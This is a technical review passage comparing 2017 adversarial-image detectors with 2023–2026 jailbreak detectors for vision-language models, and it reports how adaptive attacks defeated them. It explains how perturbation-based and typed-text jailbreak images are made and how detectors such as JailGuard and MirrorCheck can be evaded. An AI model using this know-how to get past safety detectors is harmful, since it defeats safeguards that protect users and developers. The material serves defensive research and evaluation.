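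Adversarial images are also harder to find for some detectors than for others. Xu and colleagues point out that MagNet is differentiable end to end, so standard attacks can work on it directly. Rounding isn't differentiable, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same and so doesn't show which direction to change the pixel. This makes the search slower and less reliable, but adversarial images that evade the detector still exist.

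### The defenders' own tests

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) presented an adaptive attack on an early version of feature squeezing. Xu and colleagues adapted the attack code to their final MNIST detector, which combines 1-bit rounding with a 2 × 2 median filter, and ran it on 100 digits. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, around 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack. Xu and colleagues did not test it on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they had no suitable implementation of the non-local means filter.

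They also tried a randomised detector, which draws the cutoff between black and white at random instead of fixing it at 0.5. The table gives the attacker's success rates:

| Attacker's goal | Fixed cutoff, unlimited distortion | Fixed cutoff, $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 | Random cutoff, unlimited distortion | Random cutoff, attacker allows for it, unlimited distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 1% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
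| The next class | 44% | 0% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| The least likely class | 24% | 0% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Without a limit, the largest pixel change in successful attacks on the fixed detector averaged 0.79 to 0.89, which is most of the way from black to white. Many of the images that beat the random cutoff were unrecognisable. Xu and colleagues regard the results at a limit of 0.3 as the realistic ones, because many papers treat 0.3 as the most an attacker may change an MNIST pixel.

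The low success rate at that limit is plausible because 1-bit rounding removes changes of 0.3 almost everywhere except at the grey edges of the strokes. The threshold of 0.0029 also requires almost identical predictions on the original and the copy, so an attacker who can't change the copy's label can't get past the detector.

However, they obtained the figures by taking an attack designed to keep the $L_2$ distortion small and clipping its perturbations to the limit. A good $L_\infty$ attack would spread its changes evenly over the pixels and might have done better. The protection also depends on MNIST's black and white pixels. The CIFAR-10 detector uses 5-bit rounding, where a change of about 0.016 is enough to push any pixel value over a rounding boundary.

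MagNet's developers, Meng and Chen, found in the adaptive test described earlier that accuracy fell to about 0% when the attacker knew the reformer's parameters. They therefore relied on picking an autoencoder at random to defend against informed attackers.

### He and colleagues on single and combined squeezers

He and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the defence. They first attacked each squeezer separately, looking for images that the classifier still got wrong after squeezing. They then attacked the combined detector. The table compares the average $L_2$ distortion with what the same method needed against an undefended classifier:

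| Dataset | Defence | Success rate | Distortion without defence | Distortion with defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding | 100% | 1.38 | 3.86 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | median 2 × 2 | 100% | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.1 |
| MNIST | both, as a detector | 100% | 1.38 | 4.76 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit rounding | 100% | 0.214 | 0.945 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | median 2 × 2 | 100% | 0.214 | 0.205 | 1.0 |
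| CIFAR-10 | both, as a detector | 100% | 0.214 | 0.601 | 2.8 |

Median smoothing gave almost no protection, although it had been the best single squeezer against most static attacks on CIFAR-10. Some filters made the attack easier. With a 5 × 5 median filter on MNIST, the average distortion fell to 0.612, less than half of what was needed against the undefended classifier. Rounding to 1 bit increased the distortion needed on MNIST, and rounding to 2 bits increased it slightly. At 3 bits or more, the attacker needed about the same distortion as with no rounding.

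The adversarial images that passed the combined CIFAR-10 detector had an average score of 0.168, slightly below the 0.225 average for legitimate photographs. A lower score means the detector rates an image as more normal.

In the table, beating the combined detector on CIFAR-10 took less distortion than beating 3-bit rounding alone, even though an image that passes the combined detector will nearly always fool the classifier after rounding too. The search against rounding evidently didn't find the smallest possible changes. It had no gradient to follow through the rounding step, so it partly relied on chance to find images that worked. The distortions in the table are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs, and a better search would make the defences look weaker.

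Warren He and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked a detector by Abbasi and Gagné that looks for disagreement among classifiers trained on different subsets of the classes. Every attack succeeded, and the average distortion on MNIST rose from 1.38 to 2.50. They also combined three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10, including the kernel density measure of Feinman and colleagues, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The average distortion rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

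Combining detectors can add little protection, partly because images made to evade one detector often evade another. Images made to evade Gong and colleagues' trained detector also evaded the kernel density detector 96% of the time. The rate was only 21% in the other direction, so the detectors weren't interchangeable.

### MagNet against an attacker with a copy

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested MagNet in the grey-box setting, where the attacker doesn't know its parameters. They trained their own autoencoders, made images that fooled all of them, and then tried those images on a separately trained MagNet.

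| Dataset | Success rate against MagNet | Average $L_2$ distortion, no defence | Average $L_2$ distortion, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The distortion rose by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. The attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than the untargeted attacks in MagNet's own tests. Carlini and Wagner made little effort to tune the attack and expected a more careful search to lower the distortion.

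This result undermines the comparison with cryptography. A cipher is safe because an attacker who has tried many keys has learned almost nothing about the remaining ones. MagNet's autoencoders, however, were trained for the same task on the same kind of data, and an image that fooled enough of them usually fooled the next one too. Meng and Chen had assumed that an attacker couldn't feasibly find such an image. Carlini and Wagner used the original code for MNIST, but the published code lacked the CIFAR-10 version, so they rebuilt it from its description, and it may differ from the original.

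The same paper reports an attack on APE-GAN, another network that cleans images before classification. The adversarial images lay at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the cleaned versions lay at 5.8, so the network amplified the perturbations it had been trained to undo. MagNet's reformer assumes that a cleaned image lies closer to normal data. That assumption may hold for static attacks but fail in the same way when the attacker chooses the input with the reformer in mind.

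### Stronger attacks that still ignored the detector

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker could often do without knowledge of the detector. They used the same pre-trained classifiers, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, and attacked only the classifier. They simply made the standard attacks stronger, by demanding more confident errors or allowing larger changes. At the strongest settings they report, the untargeted attacks got past the joint detectors as follows:

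| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Average largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BIM | 100% | 0.900 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ | 87% | 0.831 |
| MNIST | elastic-net | 97% | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 100% | 0.070 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ | 100% | 0.243 |
| CIFAR-10 | elastic-net | 100% | 0.317 |

At the confidence level used in the original feature-squeezing tests, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 0% of the time on MNIST and 32% on CIFAR-10. More confident errors tend to remain after squeezing. The later retest also fits this pattern, since BIM was almost undetectable on CIFAR-10 at a similar distortion.

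Sharma and Chen describe most of their images as minimally distorted. This description fits the BIM images on CIFAR-10, but they concede that the successful BIM images on MNIST are clearly distorted. The MNIST changes far exceed the limit of 0.3 in all three rows.

### The dispute over distortion limits

He and colleagues reported 100% success against feature squeezing on MNIST, while Xu and colleagues reported 68% with an adaptation of the same attack, and 1% with a distortion limit. The two tests differ in several ways:

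| | He and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | the design from the early papers | a more accurate one |
| Detector's threshold on MNIST | 0.3076 | 0.0029 |
| Success rate, any wrong class, no limit | 100% | 68% |
| Average $L_2$ distortion of successful images | 4.76 | 2.80 |
| Success rate at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 | not reported | 1% |
| Adaptive test on CIFAR-10 | yes | no |

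Xu and colleagues attribute their lower success rate to the better classifier and the much stricter threshold. They also object that a success rate without a distortion limit is not a useful measure of robustness, because an attacker with no limit can always force a wrong answer.

They are right about the limit, but the argument also counts against their own figure of 68%. An attacker with no limit could send a real picture of another digit, and the detector, with a false positive rate of about 4%, would accept roughly 96% of such pictures. A success rate of 68%, or 24% for the least likely class, must therefore reflect a search that often missed images that would have worked. The same goes for the drop to 17% with a random cutoff. The attacker who allowed for the random cutoff reached the least likely class more often (28.5%) than the original attacker did against the fixed one (24%), even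 though an image that passes a range of cutoffs should usually pass the one in the middle as well.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later applied this reasoning to a different defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Its developers had tested it with unreasonably large distortions and still failed to bring accuracy down to zero, so Tramèr and his co-authors concluded that the developers' attacks were inadequate.

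In the MNIST test by He and colleagues, the average distortion was 4.76, equivalent to turning about 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white. That is hard to call small, although they do. Their result shows that the early detector can be beaten, but not whether an attacker could beat the final version with changes that a person would overlook. The results from Xu and colleagues give some reason to think that this is difficult on MNIST, though the search was weak.

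The CIFAR-10 evidence is much more damaging to feature squeezing. The average distortion there was 0.601 over 3,072 values, equivalent to changing every value by about 3/255. In a footnote, Xu and colleagues call this result similar to the one on MNIST. The success rates are similar, but the objection about unrecognisable images doesn't apply to changes this faint. The final CIFAR-10 detector had an additional squeezer and a better classifier, so the attack by He and colleagues doesn't directly measure its robustness. But its developers were responsible for testing it, and they left adaptive attackers on colour images for future work.

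### How the standards for testing changed

Feature squeezing and MagNet were not unusual in this respect. Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten other detectors in the survey that introduced the zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers. They concluded that the properties that researchers believed to be intrinsic to adversarial images were not. According to Tramèr and colleagues, developers tested almost none of their new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020.

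In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) wrote that anyone who proposes a defence must try to break it with an adaptive attack. They defined this as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, with the attacker restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may respond to the new version. They compared the final adaptive attack to test data in machine learning, which developers must not use for tuning.

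They also recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images. If the attacks are reported separately, the defence has a robustness of 50% against each, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published a longer guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in 2019. It includes a checklist of common flaws in evaluations, dated 18 February 2019, which they intended to keep updating. They warn that following the list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. A completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest known defences did not.

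Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests. They circumvented all thirteen using only well-known techniques. Developers had often tested a new defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without considering how to adapt it. They found no single attack that would have worked against all thirteen, so their main lesson is that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

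Two of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked detect adversarial images by how the classifier's predictions respond to changes in the image. One is the noise test from *The Odds are Odd*. The paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by at most 8/255, and it had also tried an attack that took the random noise into account. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the detection rate to 0%, below the false positive rate, while fooling the classifier every time.

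Their explanation also applies to the designs in the earlier sections. Standard attacks tend to produce two kinds of image. Some lie just across a class boundary, where noise easily changes the label. Others lie deep in the wrong class, with abnormally high confidence. The noise test could catch both, but an adversarial image doesn't have to be either kind, so an attacker who knows about the test can aim for the ordinary confidence and stability of a legitimate image.

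Adding sources of noise made this detector worse. It caught an early version of the new attack 17% of the time with one source and 10% with ten, because the defender had to loosen the thresholds to keep false alarms constant. Adding squeezers to feature squeezing causes the same problem.

The other detector of this kind, from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, also failed the re-evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues write that the underlying techniques may still have some value, but that only a strong adaptive test could show it.

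### If detection worked, so would classification

Researchers turned to detection in 2017 because it seemed easier than classifying adversarial images correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021; conference version 2022), Tramèr proved that this advantage is limited. A detector robust up to a distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$, although running that classifier may take an impractical amount of computing.

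Here a system with a detector counts as robust on an image $x$ if it accepts and correctly labels $x$, and also rejects or correctly labels every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The requirement to accept $x$ rules out a detector that rejects everything.

Suppose an attacker alters $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $\hat{x}$. The new classifier runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the detector's label. If not, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an image $x'$ that the detector accepts, and uses the label of $x'$.

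The search can always succeed, because the original $x$ lies within that distance and the detector accepts it. It may find some other image first, but for any $x'$ that it finds,

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust up to $\epsilon$ and has accepted $x'$, so the label must be correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

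For a neural network, finding an accepted image nearby can be an intractable optimisation problem, so the proof doesn't provide a classifier that anyone could deploy. It also leaves open whether robust detection is easier than robust classification with practical amounts of computing. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no additional training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing does. Nobody knew how to make a classifier much more robust by using more computing on each image.

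The proof therefore gives a way to check a detector's claims. If the claimed detection results imply a classifier far better than any known one, either the developers have made a breakthrough without noticing or their tests were too weak. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 made claims that implied a classifier beyond the state of the art. The results for three detectors from the earlier sections were:

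| Detector | Dataset | Distance $\epsilon$ of the claim | Implied accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ | Best known classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 ($L_2$) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ($L_2$) | at least 43% | 36% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr treated detection rates for fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case. Xu and colleagues, however, had presented their rates for feature squeezing as results against static attackers and said that they could not guarantee success against adaptive ones. Given the 67%, it would be implausible to read the static scores as a measure of general robustness.

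Defences with mathematical guarantees offer a partial test of the theory, because their robustness doesn't depend on the attack used. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% up to a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% up to 8/255. The option to reject images roughly doubled the distance at similar accuracy, as the theory would suggest.

The check can only give reason to doubt a detector's results, not confirm them. *The Odds are Odd* passes because its results imply a lower accuracy than the best classifier achieves, but an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to 0%.

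## The same designs in jailbreak detectors for vision-language models, 2023 to 2026

Adaptive attacks had undermined the claim that disagreement between predictions reliably reveals an attack on an image classifier. Researchers still began building similar detectors for vision-language models in late 2023. These models reply in free text, and the attacker tries to get a forbidden answer.

### What changes when the model answers in text

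A detector for a classifier can subtract one prediction vector from another. A vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probabilities it computes at each step depend on the words it has already written. Once two answers differ by a word, their later probabilities are based on different text and can't be compared directly. A detector that compares answers therefore needs a measure of how close two texts are in meaning.

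Answers also vary from run to run, because the model usually picks each token partly at random. If a user asks it twice to suggest names for a chat group, it will probably suggest different names, even without an attack. Feature squeezing and MagNet avoid this problem because an ordinary classifier gives the same prediction vector each time it receives the same image.

An adversarial image makes a classifier give a wrong answer, while a jailbroken model may give an accurate one that its developers trained it to withhold. If a jailbreak fails, the model usually refuses, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Defenders can therefore recognise a failed attack from the model's output, which they can't do with a classifier.

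### Two kinds of jailbreak image

A perturbation-based jailbreak is the closest relative of the adversarial images of 2017. The attacker collects forbidden requests $q$ and the answers $a$ that the model should give, then searches for an image $x$ that makes those answers likely:

$$\max_x \sum_{(q,a)} \log p(a \mid q, x)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the answer. The result can look like an ordinary photograph with a little noise. The attacker sends it along with a request that the model would normally refuse.

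A content-based jailbreak relies on what the image visibly shows. For example, a model trained never to discuss chess might refuse a typed question about chess openings. An attacker could then put the word "chess" in a blank image and ask the model to explain the openings of the game named there. Some models will answer, because their refusal training covered typed requests better than words in images.

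Attacks that use typed words and attacks that perturb a photograph need different defences. Text-recognition software can find a typed word but not a perturbation. A denoiser may disturb the perturbation but will leave a typed word readable.

### JailGuard, step by step

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that attacks are more fragile than ordinary inputs. A jailbreak depends on a carefully built template or perturbation, so a small change to the input often breaks it and produces a very different answer. The detector handles both text and images, and it processes an image in the following steps.

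JailGuard first makes $N$ variants of the input, 8 by default. It picks an operation at random for each one: blurring (45% of the time), rotation by up to 180 degrees (34%) or posterization (21%). Posterization reduces the number of bits per colour channel, as feature squeezing does when it rounds colours.

The model answers all $N$ variants. JailGuard turns each answer into a vector $V_i$ by averaging standard word vectors, which place words with related meanings close together. It then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:

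$$S_{i,j} = \frac{V_i \cdot V_j}{\|V_i\| \, \|V_j\|}$$

Row $i$ of this table describes how answer $i$ relates to all the answers, including itself. JailGuard divides the row by its sum, so that the entries add up to 1 like a prediction vector, and compares rows by the KL divergence, the measure from which MagNet's score is built:

$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{i,k}}{\sum_m S_{i,m}}, \qquad D_{i,j} = D_{\text{KL}}(Q_i \,\|\, Q_j)$$

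It flags the input if any $D_{i,j}$ reaches a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.025 for images. Nearly every step has a counterpart in feature squeezing:

| Step | Feature squeezing, final version | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input | one copy from each fixed squeezer | 8 variants from randomly chosen operations |
| Collect outputs | a prediction vector for the original and each copy | a text answer for each variant |
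| Measure disagreement | $L_1$ distance | divergence between rows of similarities |
| Choose the pairs | each copy with the original | the variants with one another |
| Combine the scores | take the largest | take the largest |
| Set the threshold | from legitimate images | from legitimate inputs and attacks |

For example, suppose $N = 4$ and someone asks what a photograph shows. Three variants produce "A brown dog on a beach", "A dog running on the sand" and "A dog playing by the sea". The fourth produces "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Let the three descriptions have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.5 to the refusal. The row for the first description is (1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5), and dividing it by its sum, 3.3, gives (0.303, 0.273, 0.273, 0.152). The row for the refusal is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1), which becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) when divided by its sum, 2.5. The divergence is only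 about 0.003 between two descriptions but reaches 0.181 between the refusal and a description, so JailGuard flags the input.

The result depends on how different the odd answer is from the other three:

| Similarity of the fourth answer to the others | Largest divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 | accepted |
| 0.7 | 0.042 | flagged |
| 0.5 | 0.181 | flagged |

The middle row could be a harmless answer in unusual words. JailGuard measures disagreement and doesn't check whether any of the answers is harmful.

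### The effect of comparing variants with one another

The first version of feature squeezing also compared altered copies with one another, but JailGuard leaves out the model's answer to the original input. If the changes broke an attack in all eight variants, the model would refuse eight times, and its answers would agree almost perfectly. Comparing them with the original answer would expose the attack, but JailGuard instead uses a separate rule that flags any input for which every answer contains a refusal phrase.

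At the other extreme, a jailbreak that survives every change produces eight similar forbidden answers and a low score, so the main test misses it. The test therefore works best when the changes break the attack in some variants but not in others. Feature squeezing also misses adversarial images that survive its changes.

### JailGuard's own results

Zhang and colleagues tested image inputs on MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model from 2023. They used 200 perturbation-based jailbreaks, 200 images with typed text and 600 harmless inputs, and kept only attacks that had succeeded against the model. They class the typed-text images as hijacking attacks, which redirect a model to a different task, but these images replaced sensitive words in harmful requests, so they fit the content-based kind.

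They report accuracy, precision and recall, where recall is the detection rate and precision is the share of alarms that are real. The number of inputs of each kind makes it possible to work out the false positive rate:

| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, blurring only | 76.25% | 18.3% | 79.50% |
| JailGuard, posterization only | 75.75% | 18.3% | 79.30% |
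| JailGuard, rotation only | 77.25% | 17.8% | 80.20% |
| JailGuard, all three | 88.25% | 20.7% | 82.90% |
| ECSO, the best competitor | 34.00% | 4.8% | 70.70% |

ECSO prompts the model itself to judge whether the input or its answer is harmful. JailGuard detected far more of the attacks than ECSO but raised more than four times as many false alarms, so its 12-point lead in accuracy depends on 40% of the test inputs being attacks. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 0.4% of JailGuard's alarms would be real.

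The scores may also be somewhat too high. Zhang and colleagues used 70% of their data, including attacks, to choose the operations, their probabilities and the threshold, then reported results on the whole dataset. They warn that performance may drop on attacks outside the dataset, and recommend retuning the settings for each model.

Open-ended requests, like the one for group names, cause many of the false alarms, but factual questions can cause them too. When asked whether Antarctica lies at the North or South Pole, the model usually gave the right answer in much the same words, but a differently worded answer raised the divergence to 0.11. Making more variants increases the risk of a false alarm because JailGuard uses the largest divergence among all pairs. In a smaller test, increasing the number of variants from 2 to 32 raised the detection rate on images from 60% to 100%, but accuracy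 for most mutation methods peaked at between 6 and 14 variants and then fell.

Generating the extra answers also uses computing time or memory. Zhang and colleagues estimate that processing eight variants in one batch takes one or two seconds and about 25% more memory than the model alone.

JailGuard's adaptive test covered only text. Two of JailGuard's text operations mainly change sentences with frequently repeated words, so the attacker added harmless text full of repeated words to draw the changes away from the jailbreak. The detection rate fell from 90% to 84% for one operation and from 84% to 82.5% for the other. The attacker did not search for a jailbreak that would survive the changes, so the small drop is weak evidence that JailGuard would withstand an informed attacker.

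### CIDER: how denoising changes the match between image and request

JailGuard can detect an attack only after the model has answered. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, proposed CIDER, a detector that checks the input before the model answers. (Yue Xu leads this group, and Weilin Xu leads the feature-squeezing group.) CIDER targets only perturbation-based jailbreaks.

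The detector relies on encoders, networks that turn an image or a text into a vector representing its meaning, called an embedding. Yue Xu and colleagues took their encoders from the open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They paired 40 harmful requests with five adversarial and five clean images, and found that the adversarial images were almost always closer in meaning to the request than the clean ones. The optimisation seems to encode some of the forbidden content in the pixels.

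The similarity varied too much between requests to serve as a score by itself, so CIDER measures how far it falls when a denoiser cleans the image:

$$\langle E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{img}} \rangle - \langle E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{denoised}} \rangle > \tau$$

Here $E$ is an embedding, the angle brackets denote cosine similarity and $\tau$ is the threshold. The denoiser runs for 350 steps, and CIDER repeats the comparison every 50 steps. If the drop exceeds $\tau$ in any of these comparisons, the system refuses the request.

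CIDER uses prediction inconsistency with a similarity score in place of the class probabilities. Like Weilin Xu's group, Yue Xu and colleagues found that cleaning images was more useful for detection than for repair, since many denoised images still jailbroke the model. When they replaced CIDER's diffusion-based denoiser with non-local means, one of the feature-squeezing filters, the average attack success rate on four open models rose from 3.16% to 5.13%.

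CIDER's detection rates, all from 2024, were:

| Source of the requests or the attack | Text-image pairs | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests, images from Qi and colleagues' attack | 800 | 79.69% |
| RedTeam-2k requests, images made in a similar way | 800 | 81.37% |
| Images from another attack, ImgJP | 800 | 93.87% |

These rates cover all attempted attacks, including those that fail, while JailGuard's cover only successful ones. CIDER missed about a fifth of the HarmBench pairs, but the attack's success rate on LLaVA still fell from 60% to 0%, so every missed pair must have failed against that model. On MiniGPT-4 the success rate fell from 57% to 9%. CIDER added only about one second per input. Its result does not depend on the model it protects, whereas JailGuard's detection rate in the same test ranged from 32% to 94% depending on the model.

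The protected models scored about 30% lower overall on MM-Vet, a benchmark of everyday image questions. Yue Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to CIDER refusing every request it flags. But they had set the threshold so that 95% of clean images would pass, and rejecting only 5% of the benchmark's inputs should have lowered the score much less.

A likely reason is that they set the threshold using clean images paired with harmful requests. Those requests have little to do with the images, so there is little similarity for the denoiser to remove. A normal question is about its image, so blurring the image could reduce the similarity enough to cause an alarm. Setting the threshold on normal questions would test this explanation, though it would probably lower the detection rate.

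### MirrorCheck: drawing the image again from its caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) addresses perturbations that make a model describe an image wrongly, an attack closer to fooling a classifier than to a jailbreak. The detector gives the model's caption to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion and compares the new picture with the original. If a perturbed photograph of a dog gets the caption "a red bus", the generator draws a bus, which doesn't match the photograph.

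The two pictures differ in their details even without an attack, so MirrorCheck compares their embeddings instead of their pixels. It flags the image if their cosine similarity is below a threshold. In one setting with the captioning model UniDiffuser, the average similarity was 0.721 for clean images and about 0.50 for attacked ones.

Fares and colleagues used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images in each test, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The results below come from a later revision of the paper. The randomised version picks the generator and encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights each time.

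| Model | Task | Fixed version, accuracy | Randomised version, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | captions | 96% to 98% | 95% to 98% |
| BLIP | captions | 89% to 90% | 93% to 97% |
| BLIP-2 | captions and descriptions | 92% to 98% | 94% to 99% |
| Img2Prompt | questions | 79% to 85% | 90% to 92% |
| LLaVA | questions | 82% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo | questions | 81% | 81% |
| MiniGPT-4 | questions | 66% | 67% |

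MirrorCheck did better on captions than on answers to questions. The task is a plausible reason, because a caption describes the whole picture, while an answer such as "two" gives the image generator almost no information. The attacks also differed between models, so the task may not be the only reason.

This also limits its use against jailbreaks. When a model obeys a forbidden request, its answer may not describe the image, and many harmless answers don't either. A defender could ask for a caption separately, but the model might caption a content-based jailbreak correctly, and the picture redrawn from that caption would then match the original.

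The randomised version of MirrorCheck uses the same strategy as MagNet, which chooses at random among eight autoencoders. Fares and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knows the whole collection of generators and encoders but not which ones the detector will pick. The attack has to work backwards through the caption, which has no useful gradient because it consists of separate words, so Fares and colleagues trained a small network on 34,000 examples to stand in for that step. With seven or more encoders, MirrorCheck's accuracy was above 98% at every noise level.

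This test went further than MagNet's, but it covered only ten images, and its result is suspiciously good. The randomised version with ten encoders had a lower accuracy, about 92%, against one of the ordinary attacks on the same model. An attacker who knows the detector can always use the ordinary attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack shouldn't be easier to detect. The two accuracy figures may not cover the same mix of clean and attacked images, but the gap suggests that the adaptive attack's search was weak.

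### JailDAM: an autoencoder trained on safe inputs

*JailDAM* (2025) trains an autoencoder on safe inputs, as MagNet does. Unlike MagNet, it also uses OpenAI's GPT-4o during training to generate 40 samples of concepts for each category of harmful content.

The added concepts make sense for content-based jailbreaks. A picture of typed words is a normal image by MagNet's standards, and a small autoencoder could copy it with little error. The detector needs to represent what the words mean, and a list of harmful concepts partly does this, but the defender has to decide in advance which categories of harm to cover.

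The autoencoder may have the weakness that Bouman and Heskes found in autoencoders used for anomaly detection. The most informative tests of this design would use jailbreaks that differ from the listed concepts.

### Documented links and mere likeness

These designs resemble feature squeezing and MagNet, but the papers document only some of the connections. Zhang and colleagues cite feature squeezing once, in a list of methods that clean adversarial inputs, and don't cite MagNet. They credit their image operations to work on data augmentation, which changes training images to make a model more robust. They also place JailGuard in the broad family of randomized smoothing methods, which add noise to several copies of an input and take a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to have rediscovered colour rounding, in the form of posterization, through data augmentation.

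Yue Xu and colleagues cite JailGuard as closely related work but do not cite either of the 2017 detectors. Their non-local means filter comes from the image processing literature, as did the one used in feature squeezing.

MirrorCheck has the clearest link to feature squeezing and MagNet. Fares and colleagues cite both detectors and adapt them to vision-language models as baselines. Their version of feature squeezing compares the captions of the original and squeezed images. They also interpret MirrorCheck as an autoencoder, with the caption as the restricted internal representation and the image generator as the decoder. This shows that they knew the earlier designs well, but not that they derived MirrorCheck from them.

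JailDAM resembles MagNet in that it trains an autoencoder on safe data. Such autoencoders are common throughout anomaly detection, so the similarity is not evidence that JailDAM was based on MagNet.

### Detectors from 2026 that use the model's internal state

Two papers from 2026 describe detectors that look for jailbreaks inside the model instead of comparing its answers. One of them, *SALLIE* (April 2026), describes a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input) in both text and images. The detector runs the input through the model once and classifies it as malicious or benign from the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, before the model writes anything. The paper contrasts this with detectors such as JailGuard that change the input and query the model repeatedly.

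To get this saving, the defender needs access to the model's activations, whereas JailGuard needs only the model's answers. *SALLIE* also needs examples of malicious inputs to train on, so, like other trained detectors, it risks missing unfamiliar attacks.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), from March, offers a reason to expect a signal there. One theory holds that adding an image stops the model from recognising that a request is harmful. In that case, a successful jailbreak should look like a harmless input inside the model. The paper instead found that harmless inputs, refused requests and successful jailbreaks formed clearly separate groups. It defines a jailbreak direction from the averages $\mu$ of two of these groups:

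$$v = \mu_{\text{jailbreak}} - \mu_{\text{refused}}$$

Successful jailbreaks shifted much further along this direction than refused requests did, while harmless inputs stayed near zero. A single output may not distinguish a successful jailbreak from a harmless question, because the model answers both. JailGuard changes the input and checks whether the answers diverge, whereas the internal signal doesn't require a second copy of the input.

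## Which assumptions held for jailbreak detection

Jailbreak detectors depend on six assumptions that the 2017 detectors also depended on. Most of the evidence on how well these assumptions hold for vision-language models comes from two 2025 papers, each of which proposes a new detector and compares it with earlier ones.

In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on three open models: LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. They mixed 400 harmless questions about images, taken from the SEED-Bench benchmark, with harmful inputs from five jailbreak attacks. They ran JailGuard, CIDER, MirrorCheck and two detectors that look inside the model. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state before a refusal, and GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known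 harmful prompts. Their own detector, LoD, trains an autoencoder on harmless inputs, as MagNet does, but the autoencoder receives only a short list of safety scores, one from each layer of the model.

The other paper, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), tests JailGuard, JailDAM, HiddenDetect and GradSafe on three open models, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Its test set has 1,000 harmless and 900 malicious inputs. Of the malicious inputs, 550 contain only text, 200 are perturbation-based jailbreaks and 150 are images of typed instructions.

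Neither group developed JailGuard, CIDER, MirrorCheck or JailDAM, but both were promoting a rival detector and had little reason to tune the older ones. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* concedes that its JailGuard settings may be suboptimal. The models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters or slightly more, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Attacks are more fragile than legitimate inputs

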